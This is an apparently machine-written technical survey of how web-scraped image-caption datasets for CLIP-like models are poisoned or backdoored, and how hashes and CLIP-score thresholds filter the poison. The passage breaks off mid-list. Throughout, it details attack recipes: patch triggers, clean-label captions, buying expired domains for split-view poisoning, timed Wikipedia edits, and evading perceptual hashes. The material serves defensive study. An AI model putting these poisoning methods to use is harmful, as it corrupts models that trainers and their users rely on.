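# Filtering Poisoned Image-Caption Pairs Before Training

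## How image-caption corpora are built and poisoned

An image-caption pair is an image with text that someone found or wrote for it. Models that link images and text, whether for search, classification or image generation, learn from millions or billions of these pairs, mostly scraped from the web. No person looks through them before training begins. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by planting a few pairs, or altering existing ones, so that the trained model makes a mistake the attacker chose. Filtering is the attempt to find and delete the poisoned pairs before training.

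Much of the research on poisoned image-caption pairs concerns CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). CLIP learns from ordinary text instead of hand-made labels. Radford and colleagues argue that such text is plentiful and doesn't need annotators to vote on a single correct label. Because the text also ties what the model learns about images to language, a user can describe new categories in words and have CLIP sort images into them without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy matched that of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 was trained.

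### From web page to training set

OpenAI kept CLIP's 400 million training pairs private, so the best-documented pipelines are the open ones. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann et al., 2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of about three billion web pages roughly every month. Its software searched the page data for HTML image tags and kept those with alt-text, which browsers show when an image cannot load, screen readers speak aloud, and search engines use to index the page. Whoever writes a page supplies both the image and its alt-text, so an attacker can add poisoned pairs by publishing them on a web page.

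About 300 small machines then downloaded the images, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The pipeline dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with images that looked malicious, too large or redundant. Finally, it compared each image with its text using an existing CLIP model, which turns an image or a text into a vector called an embedding. A pair's CLIP score is the cosine similarity between its two embeddings (close to 1 when the vectors point the same way, close to 0 when they are unrelated). Schuhmann and colleagues removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This cut around 90% of some 50 billion images and left just under six billion pairs. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) had set the cut-off for the smaller, earlier collection at 0.3 after inspecting examples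 by eye.

A second open pipeline lost most of its candidate pairs before any filtering for quality. For *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) collected image addresses and alt-text from every Common Crawl snapshot between 2014 and 2022 and removed duplicates, leaving about 88 billion candidates. They tried to download about 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion pairs. Removing obscene or explicit material cut the pool to 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of benchmark test images cut it to 13.1 billion. They then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random, blurred the faces, and left the choice of further filters to whoever trains on the pool.

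Both groups released their collections as lists of web addresses with the accompanying text, so anyone training on them has to download the images again. Some images will be gone by then, and others may have changed, for instance because someone else has bought the expired domain that hosted them.

### What training does with a pair

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that map images and captions into the same embedding space. For each training batch of N pairs, the software computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives an N × N grid. The diagonal contains each image's similarity to its own caption. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal values relative to the others in their row and column.

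In symbols, let s<sub>jk</sub> be the similarity between image j and caption k. The quantity that training minimises, following the form in Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}$$

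The first half measures how much each image's own caption stands out among all captions in the batch. The second half does the same for each caption's own image among all images in the batch. The temperature τ, which is learned in training, controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

This formula does not depend on whether a caption is true. It treats a caption as matching an image if the two arrived in the same pair, and raising their similarity always lowers L. How strongly a pair affects training depends on p, the fraction inside the first logarithm, which runs from 0 to 1. The gradient of that term with respect to s<sub>jj</sub> is proportional in size to 1 − p. A photograph of a dog captioned "a dog" soon reaches a high p and then has little further effect, while the same photograph captioned "a banana" starts with p near zero, so its gradient is almost as large as possible.

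False pairs are normally harmless because they are outnumbered. If a few dogs are captioned as bananas, thousands of correctly captioned dogs and bananas offset their effect on the encoders. But a particular photograph, or an odd graphic pattern that appears nowhere else on the web, has few or no correctly captioned pairs to offset the false ones. Both of the attacks below rely on this.

### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

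Targeted poisoning aims to make a model misread one chosen image or concept. A backdoor attack aims to make it misread any input that carries a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and behave normally otherwise. Both attacks were already known from ordinary classifiers when Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, became the first to try them on models trained like CLIP. They needed to poison far less than the roughly 1% of training data that comparable backdoor attacks on classifiers had required.

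In the targeted attack, the attacker picks an image and a false label, such as "basketball", collects different captions that contain the word, and pairs the image with each of them. The captions must differ because contrastive training can fit a false pair either by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's, which doesn't help the attacker. With many different captions, it is easier to move the one image. In the backdoor attack, the attacker puts the same patch on many different images and pairs them with captions that mention the target label. The automatic cleaning applied to such corpora gave little protection because its designers had label noise in mind rather than an adversary.

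Carlini and Terzis tested the attacks with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a web dataset of about 3 million pairs, and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. For the targeted attack, they chose a random image and a random ImageNet category, planted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs, and trained 32 models to measure how often the image was classified into the false category. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with 3 poisoned pairs in CC3M and 20% of the time with 15 in the YFCC subset.

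The backdoor attack needed more poisoned pairs. It succeeded about 50% of the time at a poison rate (the share of the corpus that is poisoned) of 0.01%, or 300 pairs in CC3M. Its trigger was a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one, so a trainer who checks only the usual benchmarks would not notice the poisoning.

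Huang and colleagues later reported 100% success for a patch trigger at the same 0.01% rate, also with a ResNet-50, on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs whose links still worked. The gap between 50% and 100% probably has to do with differences in set-up. Huang and colleagues wrote their poisoned captions from templates such as "a photo of a banana", which zero-shot classification also uses at test time, whereas Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training data. The two groups also used different optimisers and learning rates. Neither figure is a general success rate for patch attacks.

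It is unclear how these numbers carry over to a corpus like LAION-5B, which has billions of pairs and is some 400 times larger than the largest corpus in these experiments. Carlini and Terzis shrank CC3M while holding the number of poisoned pairs fixed, and measured how similar the trigger made the model's representations of two unrelated images. With 300 poisoned pairs, the effect stayed about the same whether the corpus held 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it held up to about a million pairs and then weakened. This suggests that, above some minimum, the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, in which case a corpus's size would do little to protect it. The targeted attack suggests the opposite, if anything, because 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million did worse than 3 in 3 million, though the two datasets differ in more than size.

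### Mismatched and plausible poisons

For filtering, whether a poisoned pair looks wrong matters more than whether the attack is targeted or a backdoor. In a mismatched poison, the caption clearly does not describe the image. For example, an attacker who wants a model to label a certain politician's portrait "banana" might post the portrait with the alt-text "a ripe banana on a kitchen table". A plausible poison has a caption that fits its image. An attacker who wants a small checkerboard patch to mean "banana" might add the patch to a corner of real banana photographs and keep their accurate captions. A person checking one of these pairs would at most wonder about the patch.

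The second recipe works because the patch and the word "banana" repeatedly appear together while the rest of the photograph varies. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of attack, called "clean-label". With a ResNet-50, it reached 95% success at a poison rate of 0.07%, while their mismatched patch attack reached 100% at a seventh of that rate. With a vision transformer, a different design of image encoder, the clean-label attack reached only 19% at the same 0.07% rate. Using accurate captions therefore does seem to make the attack harder, at least for this simple trigger. An attacker can also optimise the image or the wording until a detector finds nothing unusual, and *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the computing power to do this for every poisoned pair.

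### How to tell whether a filter works

Three measures recur in the experiments. Poison recall is the share of poisoned pairs a filter removes. The clean false-positive rate is the share of clean pairs it removes. The attack success rate is how often the trained model does what the attacker wanted on the attacked inputs. For a backdoor, this is usually the share of test images containing the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label. For targeted poisoning, it can be the share of trained models that misclassify the chosen image, as in Carlini and Terzis.

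Suppose a corpus of one million image-caption pairs contains 100 with a backdoor trigger. A filter deletes 90 of the poisoned pairs, for a poison recall of 90%, and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean pairs, for a clean false-positive rate of 5%. A model trained on the remaining pairs then gives the attacker's label to 300 of 1,000 test images with the trigger, so the attack success rate is 30%.

Recall on its own means little, since a filter that deletes the entire corpus has a recall of 100%. The clean false-positive rate makes such a filter easy to identify and also measures how much clean data the defence discards. In the example, the filter removes about 555 clean pairs for every poisoned one. At the scale of LAION-5B, a false-positive rate of 5% would mean losing nearly 300 million clean pairs.

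A filter with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still fail to stop an attack, because the poisoned pairs it misses may be enough for the attack to succeed. If an attacker plants 30 pairs for a targeted attack and a filter catches 27, recall is 90%, but three pairs remain, and attacks with three pairs succeeded 40% of the time in CC3M. Li and colleagues tested their own filter against ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that works through the captions. The filter removed 91% of the poisoned pairs and 4% of the clean ones, but the attack success rate was 94.0% with the filter and 93.1% without it. In a separate control experiment, they deleted only the poisoned pairs that the filter had caught, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they deleted every poisoned pair, the success rate fell to 1.55%.

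The attack success rate needs a baseline too. Another attack in the same study, CorruptEncoder, succeeded only 0.02% of the time with no defence, so a near-zero rate after filtering doesn't show that the filter worked against it. Measuring the success rate also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a model. Carlini and Terzis put this at roughly 100 GPU-hours per model on CC3M and 600 on the YFCC subset, which partly explains why so much of the evidence comes from corpora of a few million pairs.

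### What the defender does not know

Researchers can compute poison recall because they planted the poison themselves, but a trainer with a freshly scraped corpus cannot. In the threat model of Li and colleagues, the defender does not know whether the corpus contains any poison, which pairs are poisoned, what share they make up, how the attacker built them or what behaviour they are meant to produce. Huang and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions. Their defender controls the training but does not know the poison rate, the trigger or the target in advance.

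An image-caption corpus can apparently contain a working backdoor even if nobody planted one. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same caption, and no sign that anyone had meant harm. Yet they recovered a trigger pattern from a model trained on the dataset, and this pattern made the model misclassify 92% of ImageNet test images.

Not knowing the poison rate makes it hard to decide how much to delete. A rule that removes the most suspicious 5% of pairs cannot catch all the poison if 20% are poisoned, and if none are, it discards 5% of the data, all of it good. Not knowing the kind of poison is arguably worse, because a filter for false captions isn't designed to flag a true caption paired with a patched image. The trainer can see how many pairs a filter removed and how accurate the resulting model is on ordinary benchmarks, but neither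 number measures how much of the poison the filter caught or how often an attack with an unknown trigger would succeed. The attacker is better informed, and Li and colleagues assume that he knows the model's architecture, the trainer's data sources, and every published filter.

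## Filtering at index time and after download

Trainers download their own copies of the images from a published list of URLs, so filtering can happen at two times. The curator filters while building the index, and the trainer can filter again after downloading the images, often years later. If an attacker replaces an image in between, the curator will not have checked the replacement.

Schuhmann and colleagues released LAION-400M with metadata that includes each pair's CLIP score, the image's dimensions and a tag for explicit content. Gadre and colleagues also supply metadata for every pair, so that participants don't have to compute it themselves. A trainer can use stored scores to drop weak pairs before downloading any images, which saves bandwidth. But the scores were computed on the curator's copies of the images, and it is easy to overlook that the files at those addresses may have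 changed since.

### Split-view poisoning

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this attack split-view poisoning because the curator and the trainer get different views of the same address. They focus on expired domains. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and serve any file from the old image addresses. The attacker doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, because every download after the takeover fetches the attacker's files.

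To measure the exposure, they looked up every domain in ten datasets, three of faces and seven of image-caption pairs. They ran the lookups from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. A domain counted as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded domains held by resellers, who tend to be expensive and slow. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how many images a buyer could control with a given budget.

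They report that an attacker with $1,000 could control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. With $60, the attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of COYO-700M, a collection of 747 million pairs. The paper's table, which adds three newer datasets, gives somewhat lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%. The table below shows its figures for five image-caption datasets, and the last column multiplies each share by the dataset's size.

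| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share controllable for $1,000 | Images controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |

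Older datasets are generally more exposed, because more of their domains have lapsed. In PubFig, a face dataset from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. But a new dataset can be vulnerable on the day it comes out. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and when it was released an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

The attack only affects people who download a dataset after the domains change hands. To see whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, answered every image request with "not found", and logged the traffic. They counted a download only when one IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset and those images made up at least half of that address's requests. By this cautious count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads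 in six months. CC3M alone had at least 29 downloads a month.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. One domain in CC3M had a new owner and served different images, but these were only advertisements. LAION-400M is harder to judge because about 183 million of its images, across 4.2 million domains, had changed to some degree by August 2022, and the researchers looked closely at a few thousand of those domains.

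### What an attacker can do with the image alone

Someone who buys expired domains can replace the images hosted there, but can't add pairs or change the captions, which are fixed in the index. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this is enough to poison a model. For each of ten ImageNet categories, they chose 1,000 LAION-400M captions that contained the category's name, such as "apple", and whose images were hosted on cheap domains that were for sale. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced each category's 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture, then trained a CLIP model on the result. The model labeled six of the ten pictures as the attacker intended.

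In the same training run, they also attacked the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that the LAION metadata marks as unsafe. The filter then wrongly flagged nine of the ten pictures.

The attacks used 1,000 poisoned pairs per picture, or 0.00025% of the corpus. This is useful evidence on scale, because LAION-400M is about 27 times larger than the largest corpus that Carlini and Terzis poisoned. But the evidence is thin, since it covers only one model and ten pictures per attack, with no trial using fewer than 1,000 pairs. Any claim that 1,000 pairs would also work among billions is still an extrapolation.

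Fixed captions barely hinder targeted poisoning, since a web index already contains the varied captions the attack needs. They do rule out some other attacks. A domain buyer can't plant a trigger phrase in the captions, and he can't write captions from zero-shot classification templates, as Huang and colleagues did for their patch backdoor. To link a patch to the word "banana", he has to find buyable images whose captions already mention bananas, which could limit him in a small corpus. The clean-label backdoor of Huang and colleagues needed 0.07% of CC3M, and $1,000 buys at least 0.08%, but few of those captions will contain the right word.

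The benefit of recomputing the CLIP score after download depends on which images the attacker substitutes. In the "apple" attack, the new score would measure how well an unrelated picture matches a caption about apples. It would probably be low, so a threshold would have a fair chance of removing the pair. But if the attacker substitutes a real photograph of an apple with a small patch in the corner, the new score will probably be about as high as the old one.

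A trainer who relies on CLIP scores has to compute them on the downloaded files. Even then, the filter can work no better than it would on freshly scraped pairs. The same applies to any other check that uses the image, such as those for explicit content or near-duplicates. Checks that use only the caption can still run at index time.

### Cryptographic hashes

A more direct defence is to check whether the file has changed. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a 256-bit string, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash. The curator computes the hash H(x) of each image file x at index time and publishes it with the address and caption. The trainer computes H(x′) for the downloaded file x′ and discards the pair unless the two hashes match. A match means the trainer has the same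 file the curator filtered, so the stored scores still apply.

*Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on the training data of image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 over the older MD5, on the grounds that an attacker might pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. This probably overstates the danger to an image that someone else made, since no practical method of matching an existing file's MD5 hash is publicly known. But it is easy to create two new files that share an MD5 hash. An attacker could make a harmless image and a poisoned one with the same hash, publish the harmless one before the crawl, and replace it with the poisoned one after indexing.

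The main drawback of hashes is that they also reject harmless changes. If a website recompresses a photograph, resizes it or uploads a sharper copy, the picture looks the same to a person, but its bytes change and so does its hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M files from 2018 with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those still matched. Requiring a match would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available. Some of these may have turned into placeholders or advertisements, which are no loss, but the false-positive rate on clean images is still extremely high.

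Looser comparisons keep more data but are easier for an attacker to evade. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when an image is resized or recompressed. Carlini and colleagues consider them inadequate because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. For LAION-400M, a trainer could compare the CLIP embeddings of downloaded images with those LAION published for the originals. A strict comparison would discard a lot of data here too. When the researchers counted an image as modified if the similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99, 175 million images, over 40% of the dataset, had changed within about five months.

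A hash also detects only changes made after it was computed. Nobody kept the original LAION-400M image files, so the hashes its maintainers added presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, the published hash would match the poisoned file.

For the same reason, hashes don't protect against content that was malicious when the curator first indexed it. The curator's hash was computed from the poisoned file, so the trainer's copy matches it. An attacker who publishes his own page before the crawl also writes the alt-text, so the limits on a domain buyer don't apply to him. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a corpus like Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare against. They suggest accepting a pair only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites, but they did not test the idea.

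Their second attack, frontrunning, uses timing to get malicious content into the original. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, saving the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can predict when a given article will be saved, usually to within about 30 minutes, and edit it just before. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but it remains in the snapshot. Without making any edits, the researchers estimated from past snapshots and the usual delay before volunteers undo vandalism that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The estimate ignores obstacles such as blocked accounts and covers only text, though some image-caption datasets also draw many of their images from Wikipedia. Wikipedia could make the timing harder to predict by saving articles in random order. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted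 editors' corrections before releasing it.

### Who provides and checks hashes

Before the study by Carlini and colleagues, only PubFig and FaceScrub, both face datasets, came with cryptographic hashes of their images, and most of the scripts used to download them did not check the hashes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the image files. LAION-5B already had a version with hashes, but these covered only the URL and caption text, so they could not reveal a swapped image. The DataComp pool also includes SHA-256 hashes, which Gadre and colleagues label a "Safeguard for data poisoning". Three datasets released after the study's first version, including OBELISC and Multimodal C4, had no hashes.

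A published hash only helps if the trainer's software compares it with the downloaded file. img2dataset, a download tool from LAION's developers, accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the study's domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option to verify SHA-256 hashes, but it is still off by default in version 1.47.0, available in October 2026. The tool computes a SHA-256 hash of every file it downloads, but it compares the result with the curator's hash only if the user turns on the option and names the column that holds the curator's hashes. The documentation recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe", warns that some rejected images are still good, and uses MD5 in its example.

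Other safeguards at download time are meant to catch failed downloads. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 images from Incidents1M, another dataset released as links. Its software saves a file as an image only after confirming that the download is complete. This keeps out partial files and error pages but would let through a complete image from an attacker's server.

The study's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. They added that the LAION-400M maintainers had made hashes optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Given the losses measured on CC3M, that preference is understandable. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American and allied agencies, nevertheless recommends cryptographic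 hashes and warns of both split-view poisoning and frontrunning, according to a summary in CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

### Exposure since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the expired-domain count, but more recent work has measured dead links, which are far more common than buyable domains. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that about 21.4% of links failed when a sample of 12.8 million pairs from the DataComp pool was downloaded in April 2025. All of the links had worked when Gadre and colleagues built the pool. About 1.5 million of the failed links, or 12% of the sample, were on sites from which nothing could be downloaded.

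That 12% is at best a loose upper limit on the share an attacker could still buy, because many of the sites were blocking automated downloads rather than up for sale, and the largest, with 0.4% of the pool, showed a login page. It also excludes domains that someone had already bought and put back into service, which matter most if the buyer is an attacker. A larger crawl of DataComp links, which ran until April 2026, had a similar failure rate. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of the addresses still returned a file. Judging by the older datasets in the 2022 study, the buyable share of LAION and DataComp has probably grown since their release, though by an unknown amount.

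## Thresholds on image-caption similarity

Once the image files are on the trainer's own disks, the simplest check that uses both the image and the caption is the CLIP score. For an image x and a caption y, with image encoder f and text encoder g, this cosine similarity is:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

The filter keeps a pair (x, y) if its similarity score s(x, y) is at least the threshold t, and deletes it otherwise. It runs each encoder once per pair and never compares one pair with another, so the compute it needs grows in direct proportion to corpus size.

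Cosine similarity can reach 1, but matching pairs from the web score far lower. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) reports averages in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, of about 0.32 for images without printed text and 0.34 for images with it. These pairs had already passed LAION's threshold, so the averages for unfiltered pairs would be lower. The useful values of t therefore lie in a narrow band, and a small change in t can affect many pairs.

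### Fixed scores and fixed fractions

LAION applies the same similarity cut-off to every pair in a language group. In LAION-5B, the cut-off was 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for the rest. Schuhmann and colleagues scored the English pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model and the others with a multilingual version of it. They used ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, because OpenAI had not yet released the larger ones when the work began, and they kept it throughout for consistency.

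Later papers don't always quote these numbers correctly. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.281 as the cut-off for LAION-400M, whereas Schuhmann and colleagues themselves give 0.3. The lower figure is close to the cut-off for LAION-5B. The average English pair in LAION-5B scores only about 0.05 above that collection's cut-off, so a difference of 0.02 probably affects many pairs.

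Alternatively, the trainer can fix the share of pairs to keep. The trainer scores the whole corpus, sorts the pairs by score and keeps, for example, the top 30%, so t is the score at that cutoff. Maini and colleagues report results for this rule on a pool of 128 million pairs from DataComp. Keeping the top 30% left 38 million pairs, while LAION's rules left 13 million.

With a fixed cut-off score, whether a pair passes depends only on the pair and the scoring model. An attacker who knows the model and the cut-off, which LAION published, can check whether a pair will pass before posting it. With a fixed fraction, the result also depends on the rest of the corpus, which the attacker can only estimate, but the trainer doesn't know the right fraction.

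### A worked example

Suppose a trainer sets t at 0.28 and the corpus contains the three pairs below. The scores are invented, but of a realistic size.

| Image | Caption | Kind of pair | CLIP score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on a beach | "a brown dog running on the sand" | Good match | 0.33 | Yes |
| A politician's portrait | "a ripe banana on a kitchen table" | Mismatched poison | 0.11 | No |
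| A banana on a table, with a small checkerboard patch in one corner | "a ripe banana on a kitchen table" | Plausible poison | 0.32 | Yes |

The filter deletes the portrait because nothing in it resembles a banana. It keeps the patched banana because the caption is true and the patch covers very little of the image.

To remove the patched banana, the trainer would have to raise t above 0.32. That is about the average score for LAION-2B images without printed text, so the filter would also remove roughly half of those pairs. Removing a fixed fraction of the lowest-scoring pairs has the same problem, because it can't remove the patched banana without removing every clean pair that scores lower.

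### Attacks that the threshold catches

The broadest test of this filter against deliberate poisoning seems to be in a September 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues, who reproduced 19 attacks. Eight of these attack models that match images with text, and nine attack the fine-tuning of models that write text about images. The other two were originally attacks on image-only training, so the researchers used each image's class name as its caption.

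For each attack, the team built a corpus poisoned at the rate used in the original work and ran several filters on it. They then trained a model on the remaining pairs and compared it with a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The filters included the CLIP score, a filter that uses a multimodal language model to check for inconsistencies between image and text, Huang and colleagues' detector, and the team's own TraceGuard, which looks for patterns shared across the corpus.

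The corpora are small. Five of the eight image-text attacks use 100,000 pairs from CC3M, and the largest corpus has about 592,000 pairs, roughly a ten-thousandth of LAION-5B. The researchers were also comparing their own method with competing methods, and they plan to release their code only after a venue accepts the paper.

The CLIP score removed more than 90% of the poisoned pairs in six of the 19 attacks:

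| Attack | Poison recall | Clean false-positive rate | Fall in attack metric after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 4.8% | 100.0 |
| MM-Poison | 99.7% | 4.7% | 18.7 |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 3.6% | 69.5 |
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 4.6% | 37.5 |
| VL-Trojan | 96.6% | 4.6% | 96.1 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 4.1% | 46.1 |

The targeted attack and the patch backdoor follow Carlini and Terzis, who paired images with captions about something else. MM-Poison pairs captions about one kind of object with images of another. One would expect such pairs to have low similarity scores. The same filter removed at most 27% of the poison in each of the other 13 attacks.

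The preprint doesn't state t, but its figures fit a rule that deletes roughly the lowest-scoring 5% of each corpus. In the three attacks where other figures in the preprint allow a check, the deletions total almost exactly 5%. If that was the rule, the poison rates in the five image-text attacks in the table ran from about 0.2% to 1.5%. The patch backdoor's poisoned pairs would have made up about 0.5% of its corpus, or about 500 pairs. That rate is 50 times the one at which Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked half the time, though 500 pairs is not many more than the 300 they planted. The high rates probably don't make the filter look much better than it is, because a pair's score doesn't depend on how many other pairs are poisoned.

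The last column is harder to interpret. In the targeted attack, the success rate fell from 100% to zero. ToxicTextCLIP's success rate fell by only 46 points, from about 93%, so the 6% of poisoned pairs that passed the filter were apparently enough to make the attack work nearly half the time. For MM-Poison, the metric is how often the attacker's class appears among the top five search results. That rate fell by 18.7 points, close to the 20.8 points achieved by the best defence.

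The patch result is probably mostly noise. Huang and colleagues' detector removed 4.8% of the patched pairs and lowered the attack's success by 62.5 points. TraceGuard removed all of them but lowered it by only 37.5 points, the same as the CLIP score. Removing every poisoned pair should help at least as much as removing one in twenty. These reductions are also all multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests that each was measured on about eight test cases.

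The models lost little performance on clean tasks, with changes ranging from a 1.5-point loss to a 3.8-point gain across the six attacks.

### Conflicting results for BadCLIP

BadCLIP is a backdoor attack that optimises the visual trigger. In an appendix, Li and colleagues report a second measurement of it that contradicts the 97.7% in their main comparison. For each of five attacks, they measured what share of the poisoned pairs a single feature could identify if it also flagged 5% of the clean ones. The CLIP score identified between 2% and 13%, depending on the attack, and 2% for BadCLIP.

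Recall for the other four attacks is similar in both places, at 0% to 9% in the main comparison and 2% to 13% in the appendix. Only BadCLIP's result changes substantially, from nearly all poisoned pairs being caught to almost none.

A reversed sign does not explain why the two results disagree. Flagging high scores instead of low ones would have made the analysis miss poisoned pairs with very low scores, but it would not have changed the overall distance between the clean and the poisoned scores, which ignores direction. The same appendix reports that distance, and for BadCLIP it is close to zero. It would be far larger if almost all the poisoned pairs were among the lowest-scoring 5% of the corpus. So the two results must come from differently built poisoned pairs or different scoring procedures, or one of them is a mistake. The text does not explain the disagreement. It describes both versions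 of the attack as following the original paper, and both succeeded about 70% of the time without a defence.

Other results in the preprint don't settle the matter. Training on the CLIP-filtered corpus lowered BadCLIP's success rate by 69.5 points, which makes sense only if the filter removed nearly all the poison. Another control ranked pairs by the average of the CLIP score and three measures of how crowded a pair's neighbourhood is, and removed as many pairs as TraceGuard had. BadCLIP still succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 67% with no filter. That fits the low figure better, although the averaging could have hidden a strong signal from the CLIP score. The 97.7% figure is best treated as unconfirmed until someone can run the code. The appendix reports no tests of the other five attacks in the table, so it gives no reason to doubt those results.

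### Poison in the scoring model

The threshold relies on a model that someone else trained, usually on web data. Schuhmann and colleagues relied on a CLIP model to select the 2.3 billion English pairs of LAION-5B, but CLIP's training pairs are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can check them for poison.

If the portrait captioned "a ripe banana on a kitchen table" was already online when the scoring model's developers collected their data, training would have pushed the portrait's embedding towards captions about bananas, as the attacker intended. When a new trainer scored the same pair, its similarity would be too high, perhaps high enough to pass. The filter would therefore be least effective against the pairs that had poisoned the scoring model.

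A poisoned scoring model might still reject the pair. The targeted attack succeeds if "banana" scores higher than the other labels on offer, which it could do with a similarity well below 0.28. The attacker also needs to have poisoned the scoring model's training data, possibly years earlier. Neither LAION's developers nor Li and colleagues tried a scoring model trained on poisoned pairs, so this reasoning is untested.

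A second scoring model would help only if its training data were independent of the first model, and such data is hard to find. For example, OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, includes models trained on LAION-2B, whose pairs were filtered using OpenAI's CLIP.

### Text printed in the image

CLIP recognizes text in images. If an image contains the words of its caption, as a book cover or an advertisement often does, the image and caption embeddings can be similar even if the rest of the picture is unrelated to the caption.

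Lin and colleagues call captions that repeat words printed in the image "parrot captions". They ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion LAION-2B images and found text in 55% of them. In a third of all the images, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. Images full of such text were the most common kind among the pairs with the highest 5% of CLIP scores.

They then erased the text, filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and scored the images again with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Some of this drop could be damage from the editing, so as a control they erased regions shaped like the text in other images. The average fell only to 0.326. Printed text therefore accounts for a good part of these pairs' scores. With the text gone, the average is barely above LAION's cut-off of 0.28, and many of the pairs would presumably have failed it.

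An attacker could use this by printing "a ripe banana on a kitchen table" across the politician's portrait. The lettering might not need to be large, since Lin and colleagues found that small text could also dominate the score. But the printed words would weaken the attack. A model can match them to the caption during training, which makes it less likely to associate the politician's face with bananas, and the portrait that the attacker wants the trained model to misread won't have the words on it. The size of this effect is unknown because Lin and colleagues did not study poisoned pairs.

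Maini and colleagues developed a filter that covers up printed text before scoring. They had sorted 500 random LAION pairs by hand and found that in about 21% of them, printed text was the only thing connecting the image to its caption. Their method, T-MARS, has three steps:

1. A text detector finds the regions that contain lettering. It doesn't read the words, which makes it about ten times cheaper than text recognition.
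2. The software fills each region with the average colour of the pixels around it.
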